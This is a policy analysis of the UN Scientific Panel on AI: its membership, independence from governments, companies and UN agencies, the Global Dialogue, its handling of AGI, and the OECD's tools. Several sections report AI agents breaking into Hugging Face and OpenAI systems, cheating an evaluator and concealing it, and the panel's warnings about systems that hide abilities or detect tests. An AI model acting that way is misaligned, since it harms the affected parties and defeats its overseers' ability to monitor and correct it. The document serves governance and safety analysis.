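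The panel has 19 women and 21 men. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists people of 37 nationalities, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States. Eight members come from African countries.

The nationality limit does not restrict where members work. Only two of the 40 are listed as American, but at least seven work at American universities or companies. The Senegalese and Latvian members are both at Princeton, the Iranian member is at Carnegie Mellon, and the member from Saint Kitts and Nevis is at Washington University in St. Louis. Working in the United States does not make them its spokespeople, and many of the best-equipped AI departments are there. But the limit has spread influence across the world less evenly than a government might have expected.

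The members held their first meeting on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio, from Canada, and Ressa, from the Philippines, as co-chairs. The panel's July report lists no vice-chairs.

### Rules the members wrote for themselves

The resolution does not explain how members should decide when they disagree, who should review their drafts, or what should happen after someone discloses a conflict of interest. It also does not say who should write such rules. Governments write them for the climate and biodiversity panels. According to Oweke, the text is vague because the negotiators could not agree on detailed principles.

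On the day the General Assembly appointed the panel, Britain's representative urged the new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish what they agreed, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

Bengio told the Assembly in June how the members had organised themselves. They chose seven themes and set up a working group for each:

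1. the science of AI and where it is heading
2. uses in science, health, education and agriculture
3. the economy
4. security, systems and the environment
5. human rights, information and democracy
6. culture, personal autonomy and child safety
7. management, governance and reliability

Members ranked the groups and picked the one where they thought they could contribute most. In each group, a volunteer kept the schedule and circulated drafts but had no extra say. All 40 members could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings, and the whole panel met every week. After Madrid, at least one volunteer from each group joined a small editorial team for urgent decisions, which met weekly and let the rest of the panel attend.

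This was a sensible way to work for people who had less than five months and mostly met online, but it does not settle how the panel reaches a conclusion. The closest thing to a published rule is the disclaimer in the preliminary report, Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which describes the content as a "broad consensus" that no member is expected to endorse in full. The disclaimer sets no threshold for that consensus. If eight of the 40 members rejected a finding about loss of control, the disclaimer would allow the panel to keep it, soften it or leave it out, and readers would not know that the eight had objected.

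Ressa said that agreement among 40 people pulls a report towards the centre, and that governments should read it as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". This advice is useful but hard to apply without knowing how much further some members would go.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, criticise the same weakness. The panel says its mandate is to document both scientific consensus and disagreement, but Tucker and colleagues found that its report plays down the disagreement. They want the panel's members to publish how they assess evidence, what they count as consensus and how they treat minority views. Virginia Dignum served on the Advisory Body that proposed the panel, so at least one of these critics supported creating it.

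Bengio said the panel might set up a way to consult outside experts and interested groups. Such consultation is most needed for the thematic briefs because, according to Oweke, they go through less scientific scrutiny than the yearly report. These briefs include the one on loss of control, which is the panel's most relevant publication for AGI so far.

### Independence from governments

IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* reported that Guterres called the panel "fully independent" when he proposed its members. Its independence is easier to judge if one asks whether an outsider could influence its conclusions by choosing the experts, setting their questions, editing their text, paying their costs or shutting the panel down.

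Governments cannot edit the panel's report. According to the UN's FAQ, the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", and the members say they have full discretion over their report. This is stronger protection than scientists have on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where governments approve summaries line by line.

Governments can suggest questions to the panel. In June the European Union proposed nine subjects for briefs, from the labour market to cyberattacks. The panel can ignore such suggestions, but three of its four named donors are governments, and two of those are EU members. There is no evidence that any donor has tried to use its funding to influence the panel.

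Member states can also close the panel. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, about seventeen months before the members' terms end. The draft of 4 June required a review, but the final text only allows a decision, and it is unclear what happens if the Assembly makes none. The members will publish their first full report a few months before that session, so those who want the panel to survive may be tempted to avoid offending a large group of states.

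Some members also have close ties to their own governments. Ukraine objected to Russia's nominee, Andrei Neznamov, citing his links to Russian institutions, including "managing" a leading state-owned bank. Neznamov does not run the bank, Sberbank, but is a managing director there for human-centric AI. He also chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. Both serve on the panel "in a personal capacity", which means they take no instructions as members but does not change who employs or appoints them at home. A rule against all such ties would exclude many of the people who know most about AI policy.

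### Independence from companies and their funders

Governments agreed much more readily that the panel should be independent of technology companies. Even so, Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. The UN's biographies show who they are:

- Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft research laboratory in Kenya.
- Joëlle Barral leads AI research at Google DeepMind.
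- Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta.
- Silvio Savarese is the chief scientist of Salesforce.

Several others have founded smaller AI firms. None of the biographies mentions a job at OpenAI or Anthropic.

There is a good argument for including scientists who work at companies. The International Chamber of Commerce pointed out that many AI breakthroughs come from companies, so a panel without their scientists would know less about current systems. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise in which companies would sit on a separate advisory council and each working group could include up to three experts with ties to industry. Governments chose a looser rule that allowed two employees of the same company to be full members.

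Four of the 40 members cannot impose a conclusion, but they may have more influence over a draft, because the seven working groups average fewer than six members each. In a group that small, one company scientist could easily write the first version of a passage about their company's products. Members of other groups can challenge it if they have the time and know the subject.

The usual remedy for conflicts of interest is to disclose interests and keep people from working on subjects where they have one. The panel's members must disclose their interests, but the UN has not published their individual declarations. Tucker and colleagues compare this with three other bodies. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable public database of its experts' interests, the World Health Organization discloses them ahead of meetings and reports, and the climate panel keeps the forms confidential but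 has a standing committee to review them. Tucker and colleagues recommend public declarations, a standing committee and rules on when a member must step aside. A simple first rule could be that nobody drafts a passage about their own employer's models.

In June, the EU's representative went further, arguing that organisations connected to members should have no access to the panel's internal discussions, and asked how the panel manages conflicts in practice. Such a ban would be hard to enforce, because a member who works at a company has many chances to talk to colleagues there.

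Donors could also influence the panel. Those named are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology sector. Tucker and colleagues note that the report gives no amounts or conditions. They stress that this is not evidence of capture, but see it as a reason for detailed disclosure. They suggest a pooled fund, so that no government's gift could be traced to a particular piece of work. Tech Policy Press, which published their article, disclosed that it has received grants from Omidyar Network.

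On 25 September 2026, Ahmed (2026) reported in the British newspaper Byline Times that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it assesses. According to Ahmed, the UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest.

That acknowledgement weakens the UN's assurances, because its FAQ presents members' disclosures as the main safeguard of impartiality. Either members declared these ties and the public had no way of knowing, or they did not declare them and the safeguard failed. A conflict of interest *could* bias someone, but to find out whether it did, readers would need to know who had which tie and which passages that person worked on.

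The panel's publications show little sign that money from OpenAI's funders influenced them. Four days before the Byline Times report appeared, the panel published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI's own agents carried out. It is also unclear what findings an investor in AI companies would want, since mild ones might keep regulators away but warnings about extremely powerful systems can serve as advertising. The report is therefore a strong argument for publishing the declarations, but a much weaker argument for distrusting the panel's findings.

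Companies can also influence the panel through the evidence it uses. Tucker and colleagues observe that the panel warns about developers who assess their own systems, yet relies heavily on those developers' test results for its claims about what AI can do. Publishing every member's shareholdings would not solve this, because outsiders have few other results to use.

### Independence from the UN's own agencies

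Diplomats also worried that the UN itself would interfere with the panel. Oweke describes agencies that compete for shrinking donations, fight over who is responsible for AI, and lobby governments for wording that favours them. Governments wanted the UN to handle the panel's logistics but stay out of its content. They were also unwilling to give that job to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, so the resolution calls for support from across the UN system.

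In practice, that office coordinates the secretariat. It works under Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy, with staff from the ITU and UNESCO. The office, the ITU and UNESCO also reviewed the candidates, according to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*. *Call for applications for the Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from Portugal's science foundation, FCT, described the panel as belonging to all three.

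The FAQ limits the secretariat to logistics, administration and whatever other help the panel requests, and bars it from directing the panel's scientific work. But members who work on the panel in their spare time will need a lot of help, and whoever prepares the agenda, summarises the literature and edits the drafts can influence a report without giving any instructions. Tucker and colleagues want a clear barrier between the scientific work and the digital office, which has its own policies to promote.

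The agencies also have rival projects. On 8 July 2026, the day after the first Global Dialogue ended, the ITU planned to open an AI for Good Global Commission in Geneva. Common Dreams, citing Axios, listed the head of Amazon and a co-founder of Anthropic among its members, and the head of Salesforce as a co-chair. The ITU also helps to staff the Scientific Panel, which is supposed to keep its distance from technology companies.

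### The Global Dialogue

Every member state can attend the Global Dialogue, along with companies, researchers and campaign groups. It meets once a year for up to two days, alongside a larger UN conference, alternating between Geneva and New York. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, who choose the main topics and write a summary. The Dialogue cannot make or enforce rules.

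The panel's mandate does not list AGI as a subject, but two of the listed subjects, "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems and "robust human oversight", are broad enough to include it. Most of the others concern development, human rights and the gap between rich and poor countries.

Governments launched the Dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025 and held its first working session in Geneva the following July, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. El Salvador's representative had told the Assembly in June that the discussions would cover the opportunities and effects of AI, gaps between countries, safety and human rights. She hoped panel members would join these discussions as well as present their report.

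The panel released its report of nearly 60 pages on Wednesday 1 July, and the session opened the following Monday. Delegations had only two full working days to read it and get instructions from their capitals. The resolution sets no minimum gap between the report's release and the session. The two-day session was also short for a meeting of this size. If each of the 193 member states spoke for three minutes, the speeches would last almost ten hours.

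The resolution required only one text from the Geneva session, a co-chairs' summary, which is not binding. Some participants prefer a non-binding outcome. The International Chamber of Commerce argued that without binding outcomes, the Dialogue could concentrate on exchanging experience instead of negotiating wording. Derechos Digitales' *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue*, signed by campaigners, raised the concern that negotiated outcomes would duplicate other UN work. Developing countries wanted a clear outcome, and they partly got one for the second session.

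That session will take place in New York in May 2027, according to beSpacific's *UN*, and will draw on the panel's first full yearly report. Its co-chairs must then hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The result will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact at the General Assembly session that opens that September.

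The consultations offer supporters of a UN body on AGI a more promising opportunity than a special session, because governments have already agreed to hold them. Supporters could ask for loss of control to be one of the priority areas, or for a study of an international agency. But governments took only six weeks to weaken the July draft's promise of a negotiated declaration to "common understandings". A country that opposes international control of AI could probably weaken the next text in the same way.

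## Whether the UN Scientific Panel can assess AGI

If the UN Scientific Panel can already assess AGI, governments have little reason to set up another body to do it. So far the panel has published a preliminary report (1 July 2026) and a brief on the Hugging Face break-in (21 September).

### AGI in the preliminary report

AGI appears once in the report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in a passage on how the meaning of "AI" has shifted. The members write that the term now covers agents and "sometimes even artificial general intelligence or superintelligence". They do not define AGI or say when it might arrive.

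By the AGI expert panel's looser definition, though, much of the report is about AGI. Its main topic is general-purpose AI, whose progress the members follow closely. On a test of 2,500 questions written to be too hard for AI, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in sixteen months. According to one study they cite, the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. The report gives governments a usable account of how good AI was at science, mathematics and programming in the spring of 2026.

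Each of the seven working groups wrote a short chapter.

| Domain | Main finding | Most relevant point for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| AI science | AI is moving from recognising patterns to reasoning and acting | A possible path to self-improving systems |
| Science, health, education, agriculture | Purpose-built AI brings measurable gains where local conditions support it | None |
| Economy | Gains depend on investment in skills and data, and it is unclear who will get them | A scenario in which AI automates all work |
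| Security, systems, environment | AI is developing faster than people can manage its risks | Deception and loss of control |
| Human rights, information, democracy | AI can weaken a society's shared sense of what is true | A few firms and countries hold most of the computing power |
| Culture, autonomy, child safety | Current systems neglect most languages and endanger some children | None |
| Management and governance | More than 40 types of policy instrument exist, but few measure their own results | No reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems |

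The members come closest to discussing AGI in the stronger sense in a forecast of a few lines in the chapter on AI science. In the short term they expect larger models and early agents. In the medium term they expect networks of agents and systems that can reason about cause and effect. In the long term they expect "self-organizing and self-improving agents" and an exponential acceleration of the technology. They do not say how many years each term covers or how likely each stage is, and they cite no research for any of them. Their long term sounds much like Glenn's mid AGI, which he thought was two to five years away, but a government cannot tell from the report whether the panel agrees with his estimate or expects such systems around 2050.

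In the same chapter, the members write that progress has not slowed and may be accelerating, but also that shortages of energy and good data are hampering it. Both can be true, but a forecast of AGI depends heavily on which effect is stronger, and the members leave that question open.

The panel could have summarised surveys of experts on AGI, as it did for AI's economic effects. In the economics chapter, the members set out forecasts ranging from almost no effect on productivity to a tenfold rise in output. They then cite a large survey of economists, AI researchers and experienced forecasters, give the median estimate, and explain that the experts disagree mostly about how labour markets would absorb AI. Researchers have also been surveying AI experts about AGI for years.

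### How the members state evidence and doubt

The report is more direct about loss of control. It says the risk "grows significantly" as people give agents more freedom, and that present oversight cannot cope with systems that hide their abilities or recognise a test. It also links the risk to AI that does AI research, and says AI will be harder to control if it speeds up its own development. On one benchmark, agents beat human researchers at tasks of up to two hours but did worse at tasks of eight hours. The members treat these results as a minimum because models have improved since.

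The members do not mention experts who doubt this danger. Their list of evidence gaps covers jobs, productivity, biological weapons, the environment, supply chains, policy instruments and effects on individuals and society, but not loss of control. The evidence on loss of control is unlikely to be more settled than the evidence on jobs. Perhaps the members could not agree on how to describe the gap, or ran out of time.

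The report has no scale for rating confidence. It cites a randomised trial with nearly a thousand Turkish pupils alongside a company's account of its own model, and readers must judge which is stronger evidence. The members express most of their doubt through words such as "may" and "could". Their statement that the gap between capabilities and safeguards "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" is compatible with a probability of 1% or of 50%.

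They sometimes do better where studies conflict. They report that employment of young American workers in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. They suggest the two countries' different institutions explain the gap. Readers can see the disagreement and a possible reason for it, as they would also need to on AGI.

The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviewed other people's studies for its report and did not repeat their measurements. Officials have claimed more for the report than this method supports. In a release by the panel, the technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill described the inequalities documented in the report as "independently verified".

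Some of these weaknesses come from haste. Maria Ressa said at the launch, according to the UN transcript, that the members had written the report in about a month and a half and that its figures ran only to May. They have much longer for their first full report, so haste will be a poor excuse if it again gives no dates or probabilities for self-improving AI.

### Bengio's remark and the case for present harms

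Resistance to "hypothetical" subjects was an obstacle as well as haste, according to Bengio's complaint about the missing AGI working group, which Glenn quoted in May 2026. Bengio said the resistance came from members with ties to industry "but also from ordinary academics", so commercial interest cannot be the whole explanation. One group did look at misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, but that subject shares a chapter with electronic waste and the supply of minerals.

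The quotation is second-hand, and Glenn was campaigning for an AGI working group at the time. Ressa gave a more positive account in June, when she told the General Assembly that members found it "remarkably easy" to agree across national lines on most issues, according to the UN Transcripts record. Both accounts can be accurate if members disagreed mainly about what counts as evidence, and not along national lines. Several chapters of the report mention loss of control, which Bengio had feared it would leave out.

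The members who put present harms first have a good case. The panel's mandate is to review existing research, and researchers can count present harms. An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 developing countries have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes. Translation software has mistranslated intravenous antibiotics as intravenous insecticides for speakers of Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Governments can act on findings like these now. Few other international scientific bodies give so much attention to people in poorer countries, whereas AI companies and government institutes already fund research on loss of control.

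Concentration of power deserves attention whether or not AGI arrives. Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, so they make many of the decisions about safeguards and release. If AGI arrives, those companies and their governments will control it first. Rules that make them more accountable today would help either way.

A forecast could also damage the panel, because governments might trust its findings on child safety less if it predicted AGI by 2029 and AGI did not arrive. UNRIC's *AI explained*, a UN guide for the public, lists online abuse, disinformation, crime and mental health before loss of control over AI, roughly the order of priorities that Bengio described.

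But the panel's own main argument counts against waiting for proof. Its members describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to act but may get it too late. That problem is worst for irreversible harms. If a danger is hypothetical, the panel has reason to state how uncertain it is, but little reason to leave it out. OpenAI's agents began to escape their restrictions in May, the same month Glenn reported that members were resisting the subject as too hypothetical.

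### The brief on the Hugging Face break-in

The panel's brief on this incident appeared exactly two months after the OECD's incident monitor, which uses AI to summarise events, posted its entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). The panel's July list of planned briefs included the environment, child safety and financial markets, but not AGI or loss of control. The incident evidently changed the members' priorities.

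The page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* summarizes the agents' activity from May to July 2026. The agents broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own systems, cheated an evaluator, and tried to hide the cheating. No person directed the individual steps. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026).

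In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio explained that the case matters because it combined, outside a laboratory experiment, the three conditions for loss of control that researchers had long warned about: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and surroundings that allow it. The panel drew an immediate lesson about neglected cybersecurity basics. Its more serious conclusion was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

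The members declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. They reported that some experts find human extinction plausible while others dismiss it as highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. The brief is more open about disagreement than the July report, but it still gives governments little help in deciding how much to spend on prevention. A range of published estimates, with their weaknesses explained, would have been more useful.

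The brief reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity but makes no recommendations. The publicity was less restrained. In the press release, panel member Qinghua Lu said that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". A news-agency story, carried by Deccan Chronicle as *Facts Over Fear* (2026), then ran under a headline in which the panel warns against "apocalyptic" rhetoric. Two days after the press release, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* warned of "an unprecedented threat". The threat can be serious without doom being certain, but a diplomat following the news that week would have struggled to tell what the panel as a whole thought.

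### What evidence the panel could obtain

The members worked from disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by METR and wider research. Unlike American authorities, they could not demand records or question staff under oath. Several of those authorities have opened inquiries. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida.

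The panel also depended on how OpenAI understood its own incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue and only later concluded that misaligned strategies for solving hard tasks had driven it. If the panel had published in July, it might well have described an ordinary security failure. Waiting two months produced a better explanation, but much of it still came from the company under examination.

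Critics think the members accepted it too readily. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. In their account, OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced its rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They want the emphasis to be on corporate liability. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, had already complained that the July report hides the human decisions behind AI's harms.

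Part of this dispute is about what "misaligned" means. Many researchers use the word for a system that takes shortcuts its developer had forbidden, because training rewarded success. OpenAI can be responsible for the incident and still have a technical problem that it does not know how to solve. Liability would suit this case well, since the damage was limited and the company can pay. It would work badly for a permanent loss of control, after which there might be no court able to award damages. The panel's brief makes the related point that some losses could be too large for a single firm to cover.

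Tucker and colleagues make a better case about the agents' messages. The panel's members wrote that some agents "willingly took the risk" of losing their reward for the good of the group. A model's message is weak evidence of why the model acted, and the July report itself cautions that a model's written reasoning is useful only if it accurately reflects what the model does. The brief would have been stronger if it had described the agents' behaviour and left out their supposed motives.

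### What the brief shows about early warning

The panel did not provide early warning of the break-in. The agents' activity began in May, but the report published on 1 July contains nothing about it. The brief followed in September, after the break-in had been widely reported. An observatory would have given earlier warning only if OpenAI had noticed the activity in time and been willing to report it.

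OpenAI also disclosed that the main model behind the intrusion was a research model used only inside the company. The panel follows AI progress largely through published benchmark results, which cover few such models. The first system to meet a strict definition of AGI will probably also be internal.

The brief is more useful as a warning about later incidents. It describes the conditions governments should watch for and notes that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. The panel also published it as leaders arrived in New York. Two months is fast for a UN body whose members have other jobs, but the panel saved some time by releasing an "advance unedited version".

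The panel can therefore explain a public event to governments within a few months, but it cannot detect events that companies keep private, and so far it has not tried to forecast. Giving AGI more attention would help the panel forecast. Detecting private events requires access to companies, which the panel cannot gain by changing its internal organisation.

### Four remedies

| Remedy | Who decides | Earliest likely result | Main benefit | Main cost |
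|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI working group | The panel | A chapter in the May 2027 report | Makes someone responsible for the subject | Takes members' time from other subjects |
| Standing series of briefs | The panel | Early 2027 | Governments can compare findings over time | Less review, and fewer briefs on other subjects |
| Changed mandate | The General Assembly | Late 2027 | Could permit early warning and confidential evidence | Reopens a hard-won compromise |
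| Separate panel | The General Assembly, or a group of governments | About 2029 through the UN | Experts chosen for this subject | Duplication and a new political fight |

**An AGI working group** would need no one's permission, because the panel's members chose the present seven groups themselves. It could start with the forecast that the July report lacks, giving dates, probabilities and the main reasons for disagreement. The obvious drawback is the time it would take. Bengio told the Assembly that most members already attended two or three panel meetings a week, and a new group of six would have to come from the same 40 people. Members also choose which groups they join, so an AGI group would attract those who already worry about AGI. The panel should include at least two sceptics in the group, partly because the rest of the panel will have to accept its text. A name such as "advanced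 AI and human control" would also avoid an argument over what AGI is.

A standing series of briefs would be the most useful addition for the effort involved. Members could report on the same few indicators each time, such as the length of tasks that agents complete, the share of AI research that AI does, and reported cases of agents evading control. Governments could then see trends, which a single alarming figure can't show. If the series began in January 2027 and appeared quarterly, governments would have three issues before the Assembly's next session opens that September. However, briefs receive lighter review, and the series would compete for staff time with the planned briefs on child safety and the environment. Readers may also stop paying attention if every issue sounds like a warning.

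Governments could change the panel's mandate in the Assembly's 82nd session, when they review the Global Digital Compact and can also decide the panel's future. Supporters could ask them to restore the early-warning task that negotiators dropped in 2025, allow the panel to receive confidential evidence, and clarify the ban on military subjects. The members write in their July report that, under the current ban, even malicious uses of chemical and biological technology fall outside their mandate to the extent that they concern the military domain.

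Access to confidential evidence would be the most valuable of these changes and the hardest to arrange. The Assembly can allow companies and governments to share secrets with the panel but cannot force them to. OpenAI would be very unlikely to give details of an unreleased model to a group that includes scientists from Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The panel would need a small subgroup without company employees to review such evidence, and the public would have to accept some warnings without seeing the evidence for them. That would weaken one of the panel's main advantages, that anyone can check its sources.

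Reopening the text also carries a political risk. Governments that wanted more influence over the scientists in 2025 can ask for it again, and governments that oppose international control of AI can try to narrow the mandate or end it. In a bad bargain, the panel could lose its freedom from government editing, which matters more than an explicit reference to AGI. Supporters would do better to propose a short list of amendments and drop them if other governments demand too much in return. Even a successful change would come late, since Glenn's estimate for self-improving AGI begins in 2028.

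A separate panel would have the most freedom. Its founders could choose experts in forecasting, computer security and AI research, and its members would not have to weigh AGI against child safety. If a group of governments created it outside the UN, they could also let it make recommendations. The UN Scientific Panel cannot advise governments on whether to create an AGI agency. When a journalist asked at the July launch why the UN panel had not proposed an international body to examine new models, Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise its work.

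A separate UN panel on AGI would be slow to report. The existing panel published its first report 21 months after the Global Digital Compact promised its creation. At that pace, an AGI panel promised in September 2027 would first report in June 2029. It would recruit from the same small pool of experts, read the same published studies and have no better access to companies. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, treated the existing panel's design as a balance between rigour and legitimacy. A specialist panel might be more rigorous about AGI, but governments that consider the subject a distraction could dismiss its members as people already convinced that AGI matters. The existing panel's warnings about loss of control carry more weight because many of its members would have preferred to write about other subjects.

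For now, it is better to start the briefs and the working group and see what they produce. A separate panel would be a reasonable fallback if the current panel's members refuse both and their May 2027 report again contains no forecast of self-improving AI, or if the Assembly lets the current panel lapse.

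## Building on the OECD and other existing bodies

A UN body on AGI would join many existing AI-governance initiatives. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) puts the number worldwide at 2,220 by November 2025. The former presidents who met in Seoul wanted their experts to build on such work without duplicating it, but they did not explain how. Building on another organisation can mean at least five things, which need very different permissions.

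### Citing, commissioning, sharing, recognising, absorbing

Anyone can cite published work without asking for consent. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report for the World Internet Conference, which China hosts, proposed a UN-centred system. Its figures on AI incidents came from the OECD, whose 38 members are mostly rich democracies and do not include China.

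Commissioning work from another body requires that body to agree and somebody to pay. The G7, which is a group of seven rich democracies and has no permanent staff, asked the OECD to build a reporting system for the G7's code of conduct on AI.

Sharing staff or data requires a formal agreement between the two organisations. If the data are confidential, the companies or governments that supplied them must also agree. UN agencies share staff or data with each other fairly easily. For example, the ITU and UNESCO lend staff to the UN Scientific Panel's secretariat.

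A body that recognises another's tests accepts the results without repeating the work. It can decide to do this on its own, but it has to know how the testers worked, and developers may have let one government test their models on condition that nobody else sees the results.

Absorbing another body is the hardest option, because the members of both bodies usually have to approve it. AI governance has one clear example of this, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI).

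### From an "IPCC for AI" to a part of the OECD

On 7 June 2018 Canada and France called for an international study group on AI that could become "a global point of reference" for research results and good practice (Government of Canada, *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). That December, at a G7 conference, they announced a mandate for an International Panel on AI (Government of Canada, *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use*, 2019). According to United Nations University's *Why We Need an Intergovernmental Panel for Artificial Intelligence*, they modelled it on the IPCC, the UN-backed panel that assesses climate science.

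The mandate published by the Prime Minister of Canada resembles the Seoul Declaration. Members could ask the panel for reports and assessments. The panel was to draw on the work of the OECD and the UN, identify gaps and "maximise coordination".

At the Biarritz summit in 2019, every G7 country except the United States supported the plan. The United States joined in 2020, partly to influence the new body and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) says the name changed because the first Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC or climate change. GPAI opened in 2020 with 15 founding members. Yoshua Bengio co-chaired its working group on responsible AI, according to Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches*, so he has now helped lead two attempts at an international expert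 body on AI.

GPAI had trouble with control, money and purpose. Centres in Montreal and Paris ran the working groups, so other members felt that the two founders owned the project. Those members also found it almost impossible to pay for work at a centre belonging to another government. To attract countries, the founders had suggested that contributions would be small or voluntary, and the uncertain funding led to high staff turnover. Worst of all, many experts joined expecting to recommend policy, but the United States and some large European countries insisted that GPAI only help carry out policies governments had made elsewhere. The experts became frustrated and produced little useful work. Meanwhile, the OECD's staff and advisers wrote a definition of AI, a way of classifying AI systems and a method for tracking incidents.

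The merger was quick. A concept note by GPAI (2024) went to its executive council on 7 March, 4 June and 26 June 2024, and then to ministers for written approval. The partners announced the result in New Delhi on 3–4 July. OECD (2024) put the combined membership at 44 countries. The merger was easier because the OECD already hosted GPAI's secretariat and all but six of GPAI's countries were OECD members. A UN body that tried to absorb the OECD's AI work would have neither advantage, and OECD members would have little reason to allow it.

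Brookings concludes that the UN should convene existing organisations rather than build a new one. GPAI's history supports part of this conclusion. It shows that a new body fails without money and an agreed mandate, but one with both might succeed. Brookings puts the minimum funding at $5–7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. Nobody has offered that for an AGI observatory, and the observatory's proposed mandate is as open to misunderstanding as GPAI's was.

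### The OECD's principles

OECD members adopted their AI principles in 2019, and G20 leaders endorsed principles based on them that June, according to OECD background material. China and Russia belong to the G20, so they have already accepted much of the same language. A UN body could copy the general provisions on transparency, robustness and accountability almost word for word and adopt the OECD's definition of an AI system. This would save diplomats months of argument over terms.

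The principles are less useful for AGI itself. A 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks undue harm. That wording would suit an AGI convention, but it does not specify how dangerous a system must be, who decides, or what happens if a company disagrees. Negotiators would have to write those rules from scratch.

### The incident monitor

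The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects news reports and uses AI to sort them into events. It includes hazards, which could have caused harm but did not, as well as incidents. This makes it well suited to AGI, because governments need to know about near misses before a disaster happens. The monitor also works faster than a panel of volunteers, as it did with the Hugging Face break-in.

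Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, using the monitor's data, report that recorded incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Some of this increase must be real, since far more people use AI. But journalists also write about AI much more than they did in 2019. The figures cannot show how much each contributed, so they are poor evidence that AI has become twenty times more dangerous.

A UN observatory could use the monitor for public events. It would need its own channel for events that companies and governments keep private, and probably its own severity scale, because an agent that escapes its test environment is more serious than another faked video. It could also collect reports of incidents from countries where the international press has few reporters. Common definitions would help. US states have started to coordinate theirs, and the OECD has a taxonomy it wants others to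 adopt, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

### The capability indicators

In June 2025 the OECD published a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators, which compare AI with people on nine five-level scales, such as language, creativity and problem solving. According to the OECD's *From PISA to AI*, thirty experts helped link technical benchmark results to human abilities, and 25 researchers reviewed the work.

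The OECD's nine scales are the closest thing any intergovernmental organisation has to a measure of AGI. Level 5, the top of each scale, describes a hypothetical AI that can do whatever people can, so reaching level 5 on all the cognitive scales would be a reasonable public definition of AGI. The other scales cover physical skills, such as handling objects, which most definitions of AGI leave out. A government official could understand this definition without knowing about benchmarks.

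The ratings are badly out of date. OECD staff finalised them in November 2024, before the OECD had rated any "reasoning models", which work through a problem in steps before answering. Large language models got level 3 for language but only level 1 for problem solving, and the OECD concluded that AI was well behind humans on every scale. That conclusion is not defensible for the models of late 2026. The OECD promised an update for early 2026, but none appears to be out. A UN observatory could fall behind too, since the OECD has permanent staff for this work and still did.

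The scales have two further limits. First, they were made for education and labour policy, and have no level for an AI that copies itself or hides its abilities from testers. *The OECD AI exposure measure* has since used them to estimate which occupations AI could affect over the next five to ten years. Second, they stop at human performance. The OECD describes the framework as stable until AI surpasses the full range of human abilities, which is when an AGI body would need it most. A UN body could keep the format but would need new ratings several times a year, extra scales for dangerous abilities, and levels above 5.

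### Reports under the Hiroshima code

The G7 started its Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 and that December adopted a voluntary code of conduct with eleven actions for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD opened a system for companies to report publicly on how they follow the code. The original reporting form had 39 questions on subjects including risk evaluation, security and safety research.

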